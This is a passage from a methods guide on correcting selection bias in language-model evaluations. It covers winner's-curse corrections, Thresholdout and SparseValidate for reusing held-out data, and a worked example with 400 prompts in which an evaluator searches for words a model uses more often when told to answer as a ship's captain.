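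If the assumed standard error is too small, some of the luck that helped the winner remains in its reported score. Models that answered the same items have correlated errors, so the random numbers drawn for them need the same correlations.

In selective inference, we interpret the winner's score given that it won. Suppose model A scores 72%, model B scores 71%, and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points. With B at 71%, A could win only by scoring higher, so its winning score would be above 71% whatever its true accuracy. Those winning scores would average 72% if A's true accuracy were about 57%, so 57% is the corrected estimate. If B had scored 60%, the same calculation would give almost exactly 72%.

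The first answer is hard to believe, and it shows why these methods can give extremely wide intervals when the leaders are close. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, reduce the problem by adding randomness to the choice. They pick each candidate with a probability proportional to

exp(score / (τ × spread of the scores)),

where a small τ makes the top scorer very likely to win. Because they know how the chance of winning depends on the scores, they can correct for it. In one simulation, a standard method's intervals were about six times as long as theirs, while splitting the data gave intervals closer in length but chose worse winners.

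The randomness has to be added when the choice is made, so an evaluator who has already picked the top scorer would have to choose again, and might get a different winner.

Any correction can also make the estimate less precise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that the added variance can leave a decision-maker unable to tell whether the winner is worth using.

### Reusing a held-out set

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for analysts who need to consult a held-out set many times. The analyst can see the selection set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. In a prompt search, it would work like this:

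1. The engineer submits a prompt, and the program calculates its accuracy on both sets.
2. The program compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the score on the selection set. The engineer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
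5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The engineer can overfit the held-out set only by learning which prompts happen to score well on it. The threshold hides small differences, and the noise prevents the engineer from working out the exact scores through repeated queries.

Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in Dwork and colleagues' experiment with random labels. When they made 20 of the 10,000 variables informative, the analyst could still build a good program with Thresholdout.

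The main drawback is the amount of data required. Suppose an engineer wants to submit 100 prompts with a budget of ten, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. The engineer would need about 55 million held-out items, according to the formula in the proof. That figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and the experiment used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples. But many language model tests have only a few hundred items, and at that size chance alone often produces differences of several points.

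Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler program, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. A small team could use a version in which an engineer submits up to 20 prompts, one at a time, and a colleague says only whether each beats the current prompt at the 0.25% significance level. They stop at the first yes. Until then the engineer has heard only "no", so the order of submissions could have been written down in advance. An ordinary correction for 20 tests is therefore enough to keep the chance of any false yes to at most 5%. The winner's measured gain will still be inflated because the prompt was selected for passing a threshold, so the engineer needs new items to measure it.

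*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that covers more kinds of hypothesis. The method is meant to confirm findings before publication, and researchers can use it even if they searched for those findings with other tools.

### Matching the safeguard to the selection

The table assumes that the evaluator can still query the models, except where it says otherwise.

| What was selected | Noise that can bias the result | Cheapest adequate safeguard | What to report |
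|---|---|---|---|
| Items a model failed | Generation noise | Rerun the items with both the old and the new version | Scores from the new runs, and how the items were chosen |
| Benchmark items filtered by a model's answers | Generation noise, and luck in which items suited that model | Leave that model and its relatives out of comparisons | Which models filtered the items |
| Questions with a certain first answer | Generation noise | A second attempt without the pressure or hint | The difference from this control, with changes in both directions |
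| The best prompt | Both kinds | Score the starting and winning prompts on new items | Both held-out scores, and the number of prompts tried |
| The best model | Both kinds | New items, or a correction if only published results exist | The new or corrected score, and the number of models tested |
| Words or tokens | Both kinds | Split by source and freeze the list | The held-out difference, the list and a null run |
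| Error patterns | Both kinds | New items, with a correction for the number of patterns | The held-out difference, and the number of patterns tested |

### A study with 400 prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which words a model uses more often when told to answer as a ship's captain. There are 400 prompts, made from 80 templates with five prompts each. The study could run as follows:

1. Split. Assign 40 templates at random to the selection half and the other 40 to the held-out half, so that each half has 200 prompts.
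2. Search. For each selection prompt, generate one answer with the captain instruction and one without. Calculate how much the share of answers containing each word rises, and keep the 20 words with the largest rises.
3. Freeze. Save the list in a dated file, with rules for counting plurals and other forms. Generate no held-out answers before this.
4. Measure. Generate both kinds of answer for the held-out prompts. Calculate the average rise for the 20 words, without adding or removing any.
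5. Null run. Repeat the search and the measurement with a second set of plain answers in place of the captain's.

Suppose the evaluator tracks 2,000 words, each found in 5% of plain answers, and that the words and prompts are independent. The instruction either changes nothing or raises the share of answers containing each of ten words from 5% to 15%, leaving the other words unchanged. The table shows the expected average rise for the 20 chosen words in each case, in percentage points.

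| | Selection half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (null run) | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Ten words really rise by 10 points | 8.2 | 4.7 |

In the second case, the list contains about nine of the ten real words and eleven that got in by luck. The selection half overstates the average rise by 3.5 points. An evaluator who had no held-out half and subtracted the null result from 8.2 would get 2.4 points, about half the true figure.

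The held-out rise of 4.7 points would have a standard error of about 0.6 if all the prompts were independent. Prompts from one template probably produce similar answers, so the evaluator should average the results within each template and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

With cross-fitting, the evaluator would also search the second half for words and measure the resulting list on the first half. The two lists would share about nine words, nearly all with real effects, because a word that made one list by chance would rarely make the other. If the evaluator then picked the word with the largest held-out rise and quoted that figure as its true effect, the estimate would still be circular.

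The captain's answers might also be longer, in which case many ordinary words would appear in more of them. Neither the split nor the null run would reveal this, so the evaluator should also compare how often the words appear per 1,000 words.

### When no safeguard was possible

If an evaluator has already searched all the data and cannot collect more, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, the result can still be worth publishing as exploratory. Makin and Orban de Xivry regard exploratory results as good reasons for further research, but not a basis for strong conclusions.

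Suppose the evaluator had searched all 400 prompts at once. Under the same assumptions, the 20 chosen words would appear to rise by about 7 points when ten of them really rise by 10 points. The evaluator could still do a null run on the existing answers by randomly swapping the "captain" and "plain" labels within pairs, which would show an apparent rise of about 4 points.

An honest report could read: "With the captain instruction, the share of answers containing each of the twenty words rose by an average of 7 percentage points. We measured this on the same 400 prompts we used to find the words. The same search with shuffled labels gave an average rise of 4 points. We have not tested the words on new prompts, where the rise is likely to be smaller."

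The evaluator should also report how many words the search covered and which other searches they tried. They should not call the words confirmed or attach an ordinary p-value to them. If they publish the full list, other researchers can test it on new prompts or on a later model.
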